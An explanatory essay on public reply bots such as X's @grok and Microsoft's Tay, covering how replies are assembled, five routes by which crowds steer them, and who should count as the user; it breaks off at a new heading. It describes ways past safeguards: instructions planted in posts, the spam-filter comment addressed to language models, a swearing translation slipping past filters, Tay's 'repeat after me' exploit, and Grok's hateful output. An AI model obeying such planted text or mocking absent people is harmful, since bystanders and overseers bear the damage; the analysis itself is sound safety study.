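# Public reply bots on social platforms and how crowds steer them

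## What a public reply bot is and how it produces a reply

A public reply bot is an automated account on a social platform that publicly answers posts from anyone who addresses it. The best-known one now in use is @grok, an account on X (formerly Twitter) that runs on Grok, the AI model of Elon Musk's company xAI. Someone reading an argument on X can reply "@grok is this true?" and will often get an answer in the same thread within minutes. *Grok in the Wild* (Mei, Wolfe and colleagues, 2026) counted more than 7.1 million posts calling @grok in the last seven days of August 2025.

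A private chatbot such as ChatGPT may run on the same kind of model, but it serves one person at a time and nobody else sees the exchange. Most social platforms that added AI assistants kept them private. *Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) gives Meta AI on Instagram as an example and contrasts it with X, where people can summon the assistant into any thread by tagging its name. A thread is a post and the chain of replies beneath it, written by several people.

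The public setting changes what people want from an answer. *@GrokSet* (Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues, 2026), which collected over a million posts from threads involving @grok, points out that people on a social platform manage an identity in front of an audience. A question to the bot may therefore be a move in an argument as much as a request for information. The operator can also set different rules for a public bot than for its app. *Grok by xAI*, a risk assessment for parents by Common Sense Media, found that the @grok account worked under different content policies from the Grok app and was more accepting of stereotypes, abuse and hate speech. Tests of the app are therefore a poor guide to how the account behaves, even if both use the same model.

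Covert bots are accounts whose owners hide the automation so that they pass for people. Mei and colleagues cite research on one network of them on X that appeared to use ChatGPT to write realistic posts. @grok, by contrast, answers under its own name, and people call it because they know it is a bot. Other automated accounts only broadcast. For example, an account that posts every earthquake above a certain magnitude is a public bot, but replying to it doesn't change what it posts next.

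Before 2020, public reply bots ran on fixed scripts or, like Microsoft's Tay in 2016, on software that learned from the people who talked to it. From 2022, hobbyists and companies connected accounts to large language models. One company account, AskPerplexity, was active enough on X that Bobek and colleagues had to remove its replies from their data. Platforms began running such bots themselves in 2025, starting with @grok on 7 March. Engadget's *Hey @meta.ai is that true?* (2026) reported that Meta was testing a similar account on Threads in five countries.

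### The people around a reply

Suppose someone posts a photograph of a bakery and writes that its owner sells week-old bread. A dozen people argue about it in the replies, and one of them writes "@grok is this true?"

The person who tags the bot is the requester. The others in the argument, including the person who posted the photograph, are thread participants. They have not asked the bot for anything, but it may read what they wrote. The baker is the affected person, someone who did not ask for the reply but whom it concerns or harms. She may not have an account on X and may never learn about the exchange. If she finds the thread and tags the bot to clear her name, she also becomes a requester.

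The audience is everyone else who reads the reply without taking part. It is often tiny. Half of the @grok replies that Mei and colleagues followed had 20 views or fewer after 48 hours, while the posts at the top of the same threads had a median of about 39,000. A small audience can still matter to the baker if it is made up of her customers.

The operator is the company or person who deploys the bot and writes its standing instructions. The platform hosts the account, decides how widely its posts travel and can remove them. A hobbyist who runs a bot has no connection to the platform, which can suspend the account if it objects to the bot. The operator and platform behind @grok are much more closely linked. In May 2025 xAI (2025) described itself, in its answers to consumers' questions, as a separate company from X Corp.; by January 2026 Roboin's *Grok not replying on X?* (2026), a small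 site's troubleshooting guide, called xAI the parent company of X. The company was called xAI during the events of 2025, but by August 2026 its page on GitHub, a code-sharing site, used the name SpaceXAI.

### From a post to a reply

The process starts when software detects a post that contains the bot's name. At this stage, the requester has nearly full control over the post's wording, timing and location. Location matters most because it largely determines what the bot will read. Bobek and colleagues found that 79.8% of calls to @grok in the spring of 2025 came inside existing threads, so most requesters were pointing the bot at something already posted, usually by somebody else. The bot does not always reply. @grok replied to about 62% of the posts that mentioned it in the months Mei and colleagues studied, and Roboin warns that replies may stop once an exchange with the bot has made a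 thread very long.

Next, software gathers material for the model. A language model is a program that takes in text, and often images, and produces more text. It has no direct access to the platform, so its input must include any information it needs about this particular argument. The context is all the text and images the model receives for one reply. In the bakery case, it might include the requester's question, the post directly above it, the original photograph and some of the quarrel in between. The operator chooses how much of the thread to include, and this choice matters because it allows people who never addressed the bot to influence its reply. If a thread participant posts a false claim about the bakery at noon, that claim may be in the bot's context when a stranger tags the account at three.

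X says on its help page that Grok can decide whether to search public X posts and the web before it answers. If it does, people who have never seen the thread can also influence the reply through their earlier posts. A business with few mentions online is more exposed to this than a head of state, because a search may return only a handful of posts about the business.

Changing the gathering software can change a bot's behaviour even when the model stays the same. After @grok posted antisemitic material in July 2025, xAI blamed an update to what it called an upstream code path, meaning code that runs before the model writes. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports the company's statement that the update, which was live for 16 hours, brought back old instructions that affected how @grok interpreted users' posts.

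The software adds a system prompt to this material. The prompt contains the operator's standing instructions and comes before the posts. xAI began publishing its prompts in May 2025, after someone changed @grok's without authorisation, bypassing the company's review process, as Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts* (2025) reported. The Chinese developer site Volcengine reprinted the full text in *Grok 系统提示词最新完整版* (2025). xAI instructed the model to be balanced and neutral, answer in the language of the question, keep within 750 characters and say when it was unsure. It also told the model to be "extremely skeptical" and not to defer blindly to mainstream authority or media.

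That document is a template for producing a reply, with two gaps. Software fills one with the user's query and the other with a "post analysis", from which the model has to write its reply. As far as the template shows, the model at that date was therefore working largely from an account of the post prepared in an earlier step. xAI added a warning that the model should treat any results in the analysis as a first-pass internet search and not as its own beliefs. An arrangement like this probably reduces some kinds of influence, because an order buried in a post may be lost when the post is turned into an analysis. A false claim about week-old bread could easily remain, since an analysis is partly meant to report what people claim.

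Members of the public cannot edit the system prompt, but they can read it if the operator publishes it, which helps both critics and anyone looking for a weak spot. The prompt's wording also determines how much their posts influence the bot's replies. In July 2025, @grok's instructions included a line telling the model to understand the tone of a post and reflect it in the response. xAI later concluded that such lines had led the bot to reinforce hate speech already present in the same thread, in a statement that the software developer Simon Willison (2025) reproduced on his blog.

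Grok, like other large language models, then writes the reply by predicting the next token, a word or a piece of a word, from all the text so far. It adds that token to the text and predicts again until the reply is complete. The operator's instructions, the requester's question, the strangers' posts and the search results all reach the model as text in one context. Headings and special markers can show which part is which, and developers train their models to give the operator's words more weight. But this training doesn't guarantee that the model won't treat a sentence in a post as an instruction. Anyone whose words are in the context has some influence on the reply.

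Some bots can also use what developers call tools, such as search and image editing. The model produces a command, and other software carries it out. Roboin noted in January 2026 that people could have @grok generate or alter pictures by mentioning it in a post. Bobek and colleagues include a request to make the car in a photograph black among their examples. Users can request changes to a photograph of a person in the same way, and that person may have had no say in it.

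Before posting a reply, the operator may run it through an output filter, such as a list of banned words or a second model that checks the text or image for abuse. During the July 2025 incident, xAI said it had acted to "ban hate speech before Grok posts on X" (quoted in Bloomberg Government, *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts*, 2025). The wording suggests a filter, though xAI did not describe the mechanism. The public has no direct access to this stage, but requesters can word their requests so that the reply gets past it. In one exchange that Migliarini and colleagues reproduce, someone asked @grok to translate a message of condolence about floods in Nepal with added curse words, in the voice of the rapper Snoop Dogg, and the bot posted the result. Fewer than one in a thousand replies in their data were toxic, although the platform may have deleted the worst before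 the researchers could collect them.

Finally, the reply appears beneath the requester's post under the bot's name. Readers see @grok calling the baker a cheat, or clearing her, and pay less attention to the person who framed the question. The requester does seem able to remove the reply by deleting their post. When Mei and colleagues went back after 48 hours, they could retrieve only 85% of the replies in their sample, and in most of the missing cases they checked by hand, the requester's post was gone too.

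A reply that stays up is a public post, and the bot can draw on it when it produces later replies. In July 2025 xAI found that Grok 4, its newest model, would search the internet when someone asked for its surname, because it had none. According to the company's account, which Willison quoted on 15 July, the searches picked up a viral meme in which Grok called itself "MechaHitler", so its later answers drew on its own earlier output, which had been spread by people who found it funny or appalling.

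Users' posts can also influence the bot more slowly, through training. X tells users that it may share their public posts and Grok conversations with xAI to train its models, unless they opt out or make their accounts private. Because training changes the model itself, this influence can outlast the thread it came from.

### Five routes of steering

Steering is any change in a bot's behaviour that members of the public cause with their posts. It need not be hostile or even deliberate. A person who asks @grok something in Portuguese and gets an answer in Portuguese has steered it, as the operator intended. The routes below differ in how posts affect the bot, and one post can use several of them. The request for a swearing translation, for example, used both instructions and tone.

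- Learning: the operator's software trains the bot on what people post, and its later replies change for everyone.
- Instructions: the model treats a sentence in a post as an order and carries it out.
- Tone: the model takes on the manner of the posts around it, including their hostility.
- Evidence: the model relies on posts, in the thread or in search results, as grounds for what it states as fact.
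- Tools: a post leads the bot to act beyond writing text, for instance by altering a photograph.

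## Why the person who tags the bot is not a user in the ordinary sense

Companies that build chatbots design them around a user, one person who asks for something and whose wishes the model should respect, within limits. A public reply bot runs on the same kind of model, so its operator has to decide whom, if anyone, to treat as the user. The person who tags the bot, though the obvious candidate, does only part of what developers expect of a user, and other people on the thread do the rest.

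### The order of authority

A model often receives conflicting instructions. For example, the operator of a tutoring app may tell it not to give away solutions, while a pupil tells it to solve the problem. Developers settle such conflicts in advance by ranking the sources of instructions and training the model to follow the ranking. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published long accounts of their rankings. Neither account applies to xAI's Grok, but they show what developers mean by "user".

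The 27 October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* ranks "root" rules highest. OpenAI writes these, and nobody can override them; one is the ban on hateful content about protected groups. Next come "system" rules, which OpenAI can vary by product or by the user's age. The operator, which the spec calls the "developer", ranks below OpenAI, and the user ranks below the operator. Last come guidelines, which are defaults that a user can change even by implication. For example, someone who asks for a realistic pirate has in effect asked for swearing.

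The lowest level, which has no authority, includes quoted text, images, attached files and the results of tools such as web search. The model may use all of these as information but must not obey instructions inside them unless someone at a higher level has given them authority. In one of OpenAI's examples, a shop's operator passes on a customer's written preferences and tells the model to follow them for style only. The customer wants a thank-you at the end of each message and any shipping discount he asks for, so the model should say thank you but refuse the discount.

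Anthropic uses a similar scheme for its model, Claude. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and behaviour the company intends Claude to have. When it announced the document, Anthropic named three "principals", which the news site The Decoder explains are the parties whose instructions Claude should weigh. They are Anthropic itself, the operators who build products on its models, and end users. The list does not include a stranger whose post happens to be in the context.

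OpenAI uses the word "user" in two ways, which can cover different people in a thread. A user is a person who uses one of its products or an application built on its models, such as a shop's customer service bot. "User" is also a label that software attaches to a message, and OpenAI describes this label as covering input from end users or serving as a "catch-all" for other data. An operator could therefore send the requester's question and posts from forty strangers under the same label. Unless the software marks the posts as quotations, the model has to infer where the request ends and the posts begin.

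By default, OpenAI and Anthropic both trust the user a good deal. OpenAI tells its models to assume that users have the goals of an average, reasonable person, to read ambiguous requests charitably, and never to ask people about their intentions just to decide whether to refuse. Anthropic wants Claude to treat users like "intelligent adults capable of deciding what is good for them". The words "for them" matter here because it is easy to defer to people's choices when they will live with the results themselves.

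OpenAI gives outsiders some protections, though these don't give them a say in what the model does. Its models should consider outsiders' plausible goals when interpreting an instruction, should not mislead them by default, and should prefer actions that disrupt them as little as possible. The root rules on privacy and hateful content also cover people who are absent. OpenAI lists a damaging falsehood about a person that spreads through social media as one of the errors it worries about.

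The document has no section on group conversations or public threads. In one of its few examples with a second person present, a user of the voice product breaks off to say goodbye to someone called Terry, and the model should pause and then carry on. In the example closest to a thread, an operator uses the model as a spam filter and asks whether a comment on a post is spam. The comment includes a line telling language models that it isn't spam, but the model should answer that it is. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, a later update in December 2025 added a section of principles for users under 18. Another in August 2026 clarified how the assistant should relate to teenagers and added a section on being clear about capabilities and limits, among other changes. Neither announcement mentions the order of authority or conversations among several people.

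The model also cannot always detect that it is writing in public. OpenAI acknowledges that in applications other companies build, the model cannot determine how its output relates to what an end user sees. When a conversation contains a user's message, the model should typically treat that user as the person it is addressing. The operator of a reply bot can correct this assumption by stating in the system prompt that strangers will read every reply. Without that statement, the model may write as if to one person.

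### What a user normally does

The word "user" covers four roles that one person usually fills. When a woman asks a private chatbot for an angry resignation letter, she makes the request, and the model should serve her interests. She is also entitled to adjust its behaviour, for instance by asking for something blunter, and she bears the effects if the letter turns out to be too blunt. OpenAI gives a similar example in which the model reminds the person that they are saving for a house before it helps with the letter. Once a user understands such a concern, the model should respect their decision. That seems right, because the person who chooses the tone also bears the consequences.

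On a public thread, the requester often writes only a small part of the request. Most calls to @grok come inside existing threads, so a request may consist of "is this true?", where "this" refers to somebody else's post. Mei and colleagues recorded up to four posts for each interaction: the thread's opening post, the post the requester was replying to, the request and the bot's reply. The first three may come from three different people.

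It is also less clear whose interest the bot should serve. Requesters often want to win an argument. Mei and colleagues describe one of @grok's roles as an advocate, which gives a requester material to use in a dispute, and another as an adversary, which takes a position against a user. An advocate helps one participant at the expense of another, while readers, who did not make the request, might prefer an accurate answer to a partisan one.

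A person's entitlement to adjust the bot changes when its replies are public. Someone who asks a public bot to swear is deciding what everyone who opens the thread will read, whereas in a private chat they would be deciding only for themselves. Rules that depend on who the user is also stop working properly. OpenAI can set stricter rules for a user who is a minor, but the requester's age doesn't indicate the ages of the readers.

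Some permissions also lose their justification when a bot replies in a public thread. OpenAI lets its models translate or summarise certain restricted material that a user has supplied, reasoning that the user already has it and a translation adds little harm. In a thread, a translated insult reaches people who could not read the original, possibly including the person it insults.

A bot's reply mostly affects people who did not ask for it. It also affects the person who tagged the bot, since the bot may contradict them in front of their followers. But if the reply ridicules someone else, it harms that person most, and it also does some harm to the operator's reputation.

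Anyone can ask a private chatbot to write an insulting poem about a colleague, but they have to post it themselves, usually under their own name, and they can change their mind first. A public reply bot posts the poem under the bot's name as soon as it has written it, so the requester never sees a draft.

### One thread under five rules

Suppose A posts a photograph of C, a waiter standing among broken plates, and writes that C was drunk at work. C has no account on the platform. B tags a reply bot and asks it to mock C. Before the bot answers, D replies to B that the joke should be as filthy as possible, and the bot's software collects all three posts. Several thousand people will read the result, including C's employer.

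An operator could give the user's place in the order of authority to any of several people, or to nobody.

| Who has the user's authority | B's request to mock C | D's demand for a cruder tone | What protects C |
|---|---|---|---|
| The requester | The bot mocks C | No effect, unless D tags the bot too | Only the rules that nobody can set aside |
| The thread's author | The bot follows A, who wants C shamed | The bot follows A here too | A's goodwill |
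| The audience | The bot posts whatever the operator thinks readers want | Counts as one reader's taste | The operator's guess about readers |
| Nobody; only the operator directs | Depends on the system prompt | Depends on the system prompt | The system prompt |
| The requester, for the subject but not the standards | The bot discusses the photograph without mocking C | No effect, even if D tags the bot | Fixed standards for how the bot treats people |

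Treating the requester as the user is the simplest choice because it copies the private chatbot, but it can expose C to abuse. OpenAI tells its models not to engage in gratuitous abuse of individuals, but a user can lift this default with an explicit instruction. Its example is a short, balding professor of computer science who asks the model to roast him. OpenAI used the same kind of case in an explanation from March 2026, writing that the model should generally put a user's request to be roasted above the policy against abuse.

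As worded, the rule against abuse doesn't distinguish between the professor, who agreed to jokes about himself, and B, who agreed to jokes about C. The root rule on hateful content would stop jokes about C's religion but not jokes about his hairline. A model that considered C's likely wishes, as OpenAI also asks, might still refuse B's request, but it would have to make that judgement each time.

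If an operator allowed mockery only when the requester is the target, B could evade the rule by writing "this is me, roast me". OpenAI tells its models not to offer political persuasion tailored to a particular person, even when a user asks to have their own mind changed, because anyone could pretend to be the person they want to manipulate. A model has no better way to check whether the requester is the person in a photograph.

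D can also become a requester by tagging the bot. If the software then passes on both B's and D's posts as user messages, the later instruction replaces the earlier one under OpenAI's rule for conflicts at the same level. This rule lets people change their minds in a private chat, but in a thread it lets whoever posted last control the bot. If B had asked for a gentle joke, D could overrule that request.

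Giving the authority to the thread's author has some appeal, because people might reasonably expect a say over what a bot does beneath their own posts. If B had asked the bot to mock A, A could have refused. But A is C's accuser. A has asked the bot for nothing, so the bot would have to infer A's wishes from the original post, which is an invitation to shame C. This is harder still in long threads, because by the two hundredth reply people may be quarrelling about something A never raised.

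A bot that served the audience would probably do better, at least at first. People who read an accusation presumably want to know whether it's true, and a picture of broken plates can't show whether anyone was drunk. But an audience gives no instructions, so the operator has to guess what it wants. If the operator goes by likes and replies, D and D's friends become the audience, and the bot posts the filthy joke. An operator who instead imagines a fair-minded reader is really applying their own standards. Many replies also have hardly any audience, as the view counts for @grok showed.

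If nobody in the thread has a user's authority, the model treats every post as information rather than as an instruction, like the comment in the spam example. It can read B's post as evidence of what B wants, but only the operator's instructions determine how it responds. C's protection therefore depends entirely on the system prompt. The operator can protect him by telling the bot never to ridicule private individuals, but if the operator wants a bot known for rudeness, C has no such protection and nobody in the thread has the authority to stop the bot.

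This arrangement would also be awkward to use. A person who wanted an answer in Portuguese, or a shorter one, would get it only if the operator had provided for such requests. In practice the operator would write something like "answer the question asked by the person who tagged you", which gives that person back some authority, so the useful question is how much authority they should have.

One answer is to let the requester choose the subject but not the standards. B, the requester, may point the bot at A's post, choose the language, and ask for a summary or a check of the claim. The operator decides how the bot treats people, and B can't change that. The bot could tell B that the photograph shows a man and some broken plates but no evidence of drinking. It could also describe a photograph of C but decline to produce an altered version.

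OpenAI's shop example shows that a model can be told to obey one part of a message and ignore another. The shop's model could safely follow requests about style, but doing the same on a public thread can often cause harm, because the difference between describing C and mocking him is largely one of style. The operator would need to separate requests that make a reply easier to read, such as a request for plain language, from requests that change how the bot treats somebody.

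No one can cleanly separate the subject of a request from the operator's standards for the reply, either. B could politely ask for five reasons why the restaurant should dismiss the man in the picture, and a courteous answer might hurt C more than a rude joke. B could also ask how long C has had a drinking problem, which assumes that A's accusation is true. So the operator's standards have to cover what the bot will assume about people as well as the words it uses.

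The rule is also too strict for people who want the bot to make fun of them. An exception for jokes about the requester's own posts would help. The platform can check which account wrote a post, even though it can't check whose face is in a photograph.

With those repairs, this seems the best of the five for C's thread. B gets a useful answer, and C's treatment depends on the operator rather than on A's motives, D's taste or the mood of the crowd. The operator has to write decent standards and choose a model that will follow them even when a post contains contrary instructions.

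### Whether a public bot has a user at all

In the waiter's thread, B makes the request but has only a weak claim to the other three functions. For that thread, it is nearly right to draw the bolder conclusion that public reply bots have no meaningful user role and that operators should stop borrowing the idea from private chatbots.

For many other requests, the person who tags the bot is a user in the ordinary sense. Someone who sees a post about interest rates might ask the bot what a basis point is. She wants the answer, may want a simpler version, and will be the one misled if the bot gets it wrong. Perhaps a dozen other people will see the reply. Her position is almost the same as in a private chat, and treating her as a user harms no one. Just over half of the interactions that Mei and colleagues classified involved seeking information. Some of those questions were probably about other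 people, but a good share were presumably as harmless as hers.

How far the requester counts as a user depends on the request. The case for treating them as one is strong when the reply concerns only them, and it weakens as other people have more to lose. An operator therefore can't make this decision once for the whole account. Either the software or the model has to classify each request, and it will sometimes make mistakes, since a question about interest rates, for example, may turn out to be an accusation against a named banker.

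Removing the user role would not remove the requester's influence, because their words would still be in the context and the model would still be replying to them. The operator would only have left unspecified how much weight the model should give those words.

One can argue that requesters are ordinary customers. They have accounts and have accepted the platform's terms, and the platform can ban them or charge them for heavier use. When xAI opened @grok to everyone on X in August 2025, it set tighter limits for people who did not pay. Most requesters also have established accounts that they could lose. More than three quarters of those whose profiles Mei and colleagues collected had posted at least 1,000 times, and a similar share had held their accounts for at least 1.6 years. Some requesters' profiles were unavailable because X had suspended their accounts, but the researchers do not say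 why X suspended them.

OpenAI relies on accounts in this way. It accepts that some people will misuse a harmless-looking answer. For example, a person who claims to run a shop may get advice on spotting shoplifters and use it to steal. OpenAI treats this as misuse by the human and may act against the account, but it doesn't ask the model to prevent every case.

On this argument, the requester still bears much of the responsibility. The platform can trace B, limit how often B calls the bot, and refuse B further service. If B expects that, B may think twice before asking the bot to mock C. B's account also gives the operator a reason to honour ordinary preferences about language and length, because B is a known customer.

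Having an account gives B no right to speak for C, because B's agreement is with the platform and C, who has never signed up, is not a party to it. Paying for a subscription doesn't give B that right either. Subscribers may have a fair claim to more replies, but it is hard to see why paying should entitle them to crueller ones.

The argument also doesn't single out B as the user. A, D and many of the readers have accounts and accepted the same terms. The only difference is that B typed the bot's name, which D could do a moment later.

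A ban may also come too late, because C's employer may have read the joke by the time somebody complains and the platform suspends B. Removing the reply is faster, and B can probably do that by deleting the request, but C would have to persuade B, the operator or the platform to act.

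## Learning from the public: Microsoft's Tay

A bot that learns from hostile posts can spread their effects well beyond the original threads. The usual example is Microsoft's Tay, which was on Twitter for about 16 hours in March 2016, though much of what people remember about it probably involved no learning. Microsoft has not published the records that would show how much of it did.

### Sixteen hours on Twitter

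Microsoft launched the chatbot Tay on 23 March 2016. Vanian (2016) reported in *Microsoft Unveils Sarcastic Millennial Chat Bot Powered By Artificial Intelligence* that Microsoft's research arm and its Bing search business had designed Tay to write like an 18- to 24-year-old on social media. People could talk to it on Twitter and on two messaging apps, Kik and GroupMe. A spokeswoman told CNN (2016) that Tay was just for entertainment, though Microsoft would use what it learned to "inform future products".

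Tay's first tweet, a version of "hello world", went out at 8:14, according to Know Your Meme, a site that documents internet jokes. At 11:00 a thread about Tay appeared on /pol/, a board on the anonymous forum 4chan whose users enjoy provoking people. A software developer writing on the blog Exploring Possibility Space (2016) pieced together what happened next. For nearly six hours people goaded the bot more or less at random. At about 16:50 a Twitter user discovered that Tay would post whatever followed the words "repeat after me". Five minutes later somebody posted instructions on /pol/, with an example showing that the trick worked.

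By the evening Tay had tweeted that Hitler was right and agreed that the 11 September 2001 attacks were probably an inside job, as Wired's *It's Your Fault Microsoft's Teen AI Turned Into Such a Jerk* (2016) reported. Microsoft deleted many of the worst tweets and, according to Inverse's *5 Big Questions About Tay, Microsoft's Failed A.I. Twitter Chatbot* (2016), started blocking people who abused the bot. Just past midnight Tay signed off with a tweet about needing sleep. It had posted more than 96,000 tweets according to The Verge's *Twitter taught Microsoft’s AI chatbot to be a racist asshole* (2016), or about 100 a minute.

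Two days after the launch, Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft Research, wrote in *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016) that the company was "deeply sorry" and would bring Tay back only when it could better anticipate malicious intent.

Microsoft accidentally put Tay back online on 30 March during a test. *Incident 6* in the AI Incident Database lists a press report that Tay tweeted about smoking drugs in front of the police. The account then got stuck posting "You are too fast, please take a rest" several times a second, and Microsoft took it down again. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told a conference of software developers that the company was "back to the drawing board" (Fortune, 2016).

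### How Tay produced its replies

Tay's website briefly described how Microsoft had made it, and OnMSFT's *Microsoft Research and Bing release Tay.ai, a Twitter chat bot* quoted the description. The team mainly used anonymized public data, which it had "modeled, cleaned and filtered". Staff, including improvisational comedians, wrote additional material. Microsoft told CNN that Tay's responses were "mined" from public data. This might mean that the software picked out existing sentences or parts of them, but the company did not explain. In an unverified comment on the developer's blog, someone who claimed to have worked on an early version said that Tay was really a search engine.

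Some of Tay's behaviour clearly followed fixed rules. TechRadar's *We played 'Would You Rather' with Tay, Microsoft's AI chat bot* reports that the word "rather" made Tay start a game of its own, so the reporters had to ask "would you prefer" instead. Microsoft had also prepared answers on some sensitive subjects. New America's *The Perfect Tweetstorm* (2019) gives the example of Eric Garner, who died in 2014 after a New York police officer put him in a chokehold.

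"Repeat after me" may have been another fixed rule. The developer thought it was too much like a computer command for Tay to have learned it, and guessed that engineers had written it for their own tests and forgotten to remove it. After a reader pointed out that chatbots of the late 1990s had the same feature, he found a "repeat after me" rule in the published code for one of them, ALICE. Ingram (2016), in *Microsoft's Chat Bot Was Fun for Awhile*, suggested that the feature was meant to keep a conversation going, as when older bots such as SmarterChild repeated people's statements. Microsoft confirmed neither account.

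Microsoft was just as vague about how Tay would learn. It promised on Tay's website that the bot would get smarter the more you chatted with it, "so the experience can be more personalized for you". Vanian reported that Tay would record its conversations to tailor its speech to particular people. Inverse described a simple profile of each user, with a nickname, gender, favourite food, zip code and relationship status. Walker (2016) quoted in Reason a launch-day remark by one of Tay's developers about the bot getting better at talking "to you".

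Personal learning of this kind does little harm to strangers. If Tay remembered that a man liked jokes about Hitler and told him more, other people could read the jokes, but Tay would answer everybody else as before. A crowd gains real power over a bot only when one person's messages change the replies that other people get. Dennis Mortensen, who ran an AI scheduling company called x.ai, told Wired that Tay probably worked this way. He thought it drew on a growing store of text that included its own conversations. Mortensen was an outsider making an informed guess from Microsoft's public description of Tay and the company's earlier bots.

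No person approved the replies before they appeared, Wired noted. Whatever the software produced went straight to the public.

### Copying or learning

The simpler explanation of the offensive tweets is that users wrote them and Tay copied them. The Verge searched Tay's tweets and concluded that many of the nastiest were copies. The Washington Post's *Trolls turned Tay, Microsoft’s fun millennial AI bot, into a genocidal maniac* (2016) came to a similar view. The timeline from /pol/ also fits, because in the developer's reading, hours of goading had entertained the board but had not corrupted the bot. He had at first believed that Tay added the copied phrases to its vocabulary and reused them later, but he withdrew the claim when he looked for examples and found none.

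The other explanation is that Tay absorbed what hostile users wrote and then produced similar remarks for people who had not asked for them. Louis Rosenberg, the founder of Unanimous AI, argued this in TechRepublic's *Why Microsoft's 'Tay' AI bot went wrong* (2016), comparing Tay to a parrot in a seedy bar. IEEE Spectrum's *In 2016, Microsoft’s Racist Chatbot Revealed the Dangers of Online Conversation* (2019) made the same argument based on one exchange, in which a user asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist and Tay replied that Gervais had "learned totalitarianism from adolf hitler, the inventor of atheism".

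The developer found the original exchange in a saved copy of the Twitter thread and accepted that nobody had used "repeat after me" to dictate the sentence about Gervais. But he didn't think trolls had taught it to Tay either. He thought the software had linked Hitler, totalitarianism and atheism because the words appear together in a large body of text, and had then fitted them into a sentence about Gervais. Microsoft could have collected that text months before the launch.

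An offensive tweet that no user dictated does not by itself show that Tay learned it from the crowd. Better evidence would be an earlier message to Tay containing the same unusual phrase, or Tay's answers to the same question from before and after the crowd arrived. Microsoft had the logs, but outsiders could see only the public tweets, which the company was deleting.

The table sorts the best-documented tweets by what reporters recorded about the prompts.

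| Tay's tweet | Prompt | Explanation that fits |
|---|---|---|
| A defence of Hitler that begins "Repeat after me" (Nextgov) | Not reported, but the command appears in the tweet | Copying, probably |
| Gervais learned from Hitler (The Verge) | A question about whether he was an atheist | Learning, or text from before the launch |
| The Holocaust "was made up" (New America) | A question about whether it happened | Learning, or text from before the launch |
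| Praise for Caitlyn Jenner, and an insult (The Verge) | Her former name; no request to repeat anything | Learning, or text from before the launch |
| Feminism is a "cancer"; "i love feminism now" (The Verge) | Not reported | Unclear |
| Hitler would have done a better job than the president (Ingram) | Not reported | Unclear |
| A sexual insult to the game developer Zoë Quinn (Ingram) | Another user prompted it; wording not reported | Unclear, possibly copying |
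| "Gamer Gate sux" (The Washington Post) | Questions from several users | Neither; staff probably wrote it |

The last row concerns Gamergate, an online campaign that had subjected Quinn and other women in the games industry to heavy abuse. Some users spent a long time trying to win Tay's support for it, and one got the reply "i think i do". Later, people who asked about Gamergate received one of a few almost identical replies condemning it. The Washington Post took these as a sign that Microsoft's staff had stepped in, while the developer attributed them to a rule against trolling. On either reading, somebody at Microsoft had probably chosen the answer, and further teaching by the crowd would not change it.

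Tay called Jenner a hero in one tweet and denied that she was a woman in another. Such contradictions count somewhat against the popular story that Twitter converted Tay to Nazism, because a bot that was steadily absorbing one group's opinions should have become more consistent as the day went on. They look more like the output of a program drawing on a mixture of other people's sentences, though these could still have included some that users supplied that afternoon.

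The record is also skewed because people saved the tweets that shocked them. One widely shared set of screenshots placed a cheerful early tweet, "humans are super cool", beside later ones about Hitler, which made Tay's personality seem to change over a day. IEEE Spectrum wrote that a "troubling percentage" of Tay's messages were offensive but gave no figure. A few dozen documented examples can't establish a trend across 96,000 tweets. The developer also warned that some screenshots came from the trolls, who could easily have left out the command that came before the tweet.

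Copying probably explains many of the worst tweets, but it cannot explain all of them. It is reasonable to guess that Tay learned some of the others from the crowd. Fortune's *Unmasking A.I.'s Bias Problem* (2018) gives this guess some support. The magazine interviewed Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft research director who had asked senior staff to find out what went wrong, and reported that Tay had no safeguards on the kind of data it would "absorb and build on". This suggests that Tay could take in hostile material, but it doesn't tie any particular tweet to such material.

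Microsoft could have settled much of this in 2016 by explaining how Tay worked. The Next Web's *Microsoft apologizes for its AI chatbot turned racist tweet machine* (2016) noted that Lee never identified the "vulnerability" he blamed in his apology. The company declined to tell NPR (2016) how it wrote Tay's algorithm, and it described the training material only as public data. It did not say whether "repeat after me" was a deliberate feature, or whether one user's messages ever changed Tay's replies to another.

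### A coordinated attack on a weak design

Microsoft's account of the cause changed over the first few days. Its early press statement, printed in The Verge, said that as Tay learned, some of its responses were inappropriate and reflected how people were talking to it. Another statement, in TechRepublic, blamed "a coordinated effort by some users to abuse Tay's commenting skills". In his apology, Lee called it a coordinated attack by "a subset of people" and admitted to "a critical oversight for this specific attack". His description of a specific vulnerability fits "repeat after me" better than it fits general learning, though he did not make that connection himself.

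People on /pol/ coordinated by sharing instructions and encouraging one another. This mainly increased the number of bad tweets, since one person acting alone could make Tay post a slur with a single message.

Many outsiders blamed Tay's design. Roman Yampolskiy, who headed a cybersecurity laboratory at the University of Louisville, told TechRepublic that the result "was to be expected" from a system that learns from its users. Caroline Sinders argued, in an essay that New America quotes, that a bot has a design flaw if people can teach it to be racist. Quinn, whom Tay had insulted when another user prompted it, wrote on Twitter that designers in 2016 should be asking how somebody could use their product to hurt people.

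Lee could point out that Microsoft had filtered Tay's data, run studies with varied groups of users and prepared for many types of abuse. Lee also argued that nobody can predict every misuse, so developers have to try their systems on large numbers of people, often in public. This argument has some merit, because small groups of invited testers usually want to help and may never think of a trick that a bored stranger soon finds. Lee's account suggests that Tay's testing had this gap, since the stress tests were meant "specifically to make interacting with Tay a positive experience".

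Even if Tay needed a public trial, Microsoft could have taken more precautions. The technology analyst Azeem Azhar, whom Ingram quotes, said it could have blocked certain words, narrowed the range of replies, or had people check each tweet for the first few days, though checking would have slowed Tay's replies. Microsoft could have afforded the checkers, since eight or nine people working without a break could keep up with 100 tweets a minute if each tweet took five seconds to read. A writer in MIT Technology Review (2016) suggested that Tay needed only enough knowledge to recognise when someone was trying to game it, as improvisers do when a drunk in the audience shouts obscene suggestions.

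Horvitz later conceded much of the critics' case, telling Fortune that Microsoft "didn't plan for how it was going to perform in the open world". Fortune added that much simpler chatbots usually had lists of banned words. The critics seem right on the main point, because although people did attack Tay, hostile users are normal on Twitter and anyone who runs a bot there should expect them from the first day.

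### The precedent in China and a warning from a game

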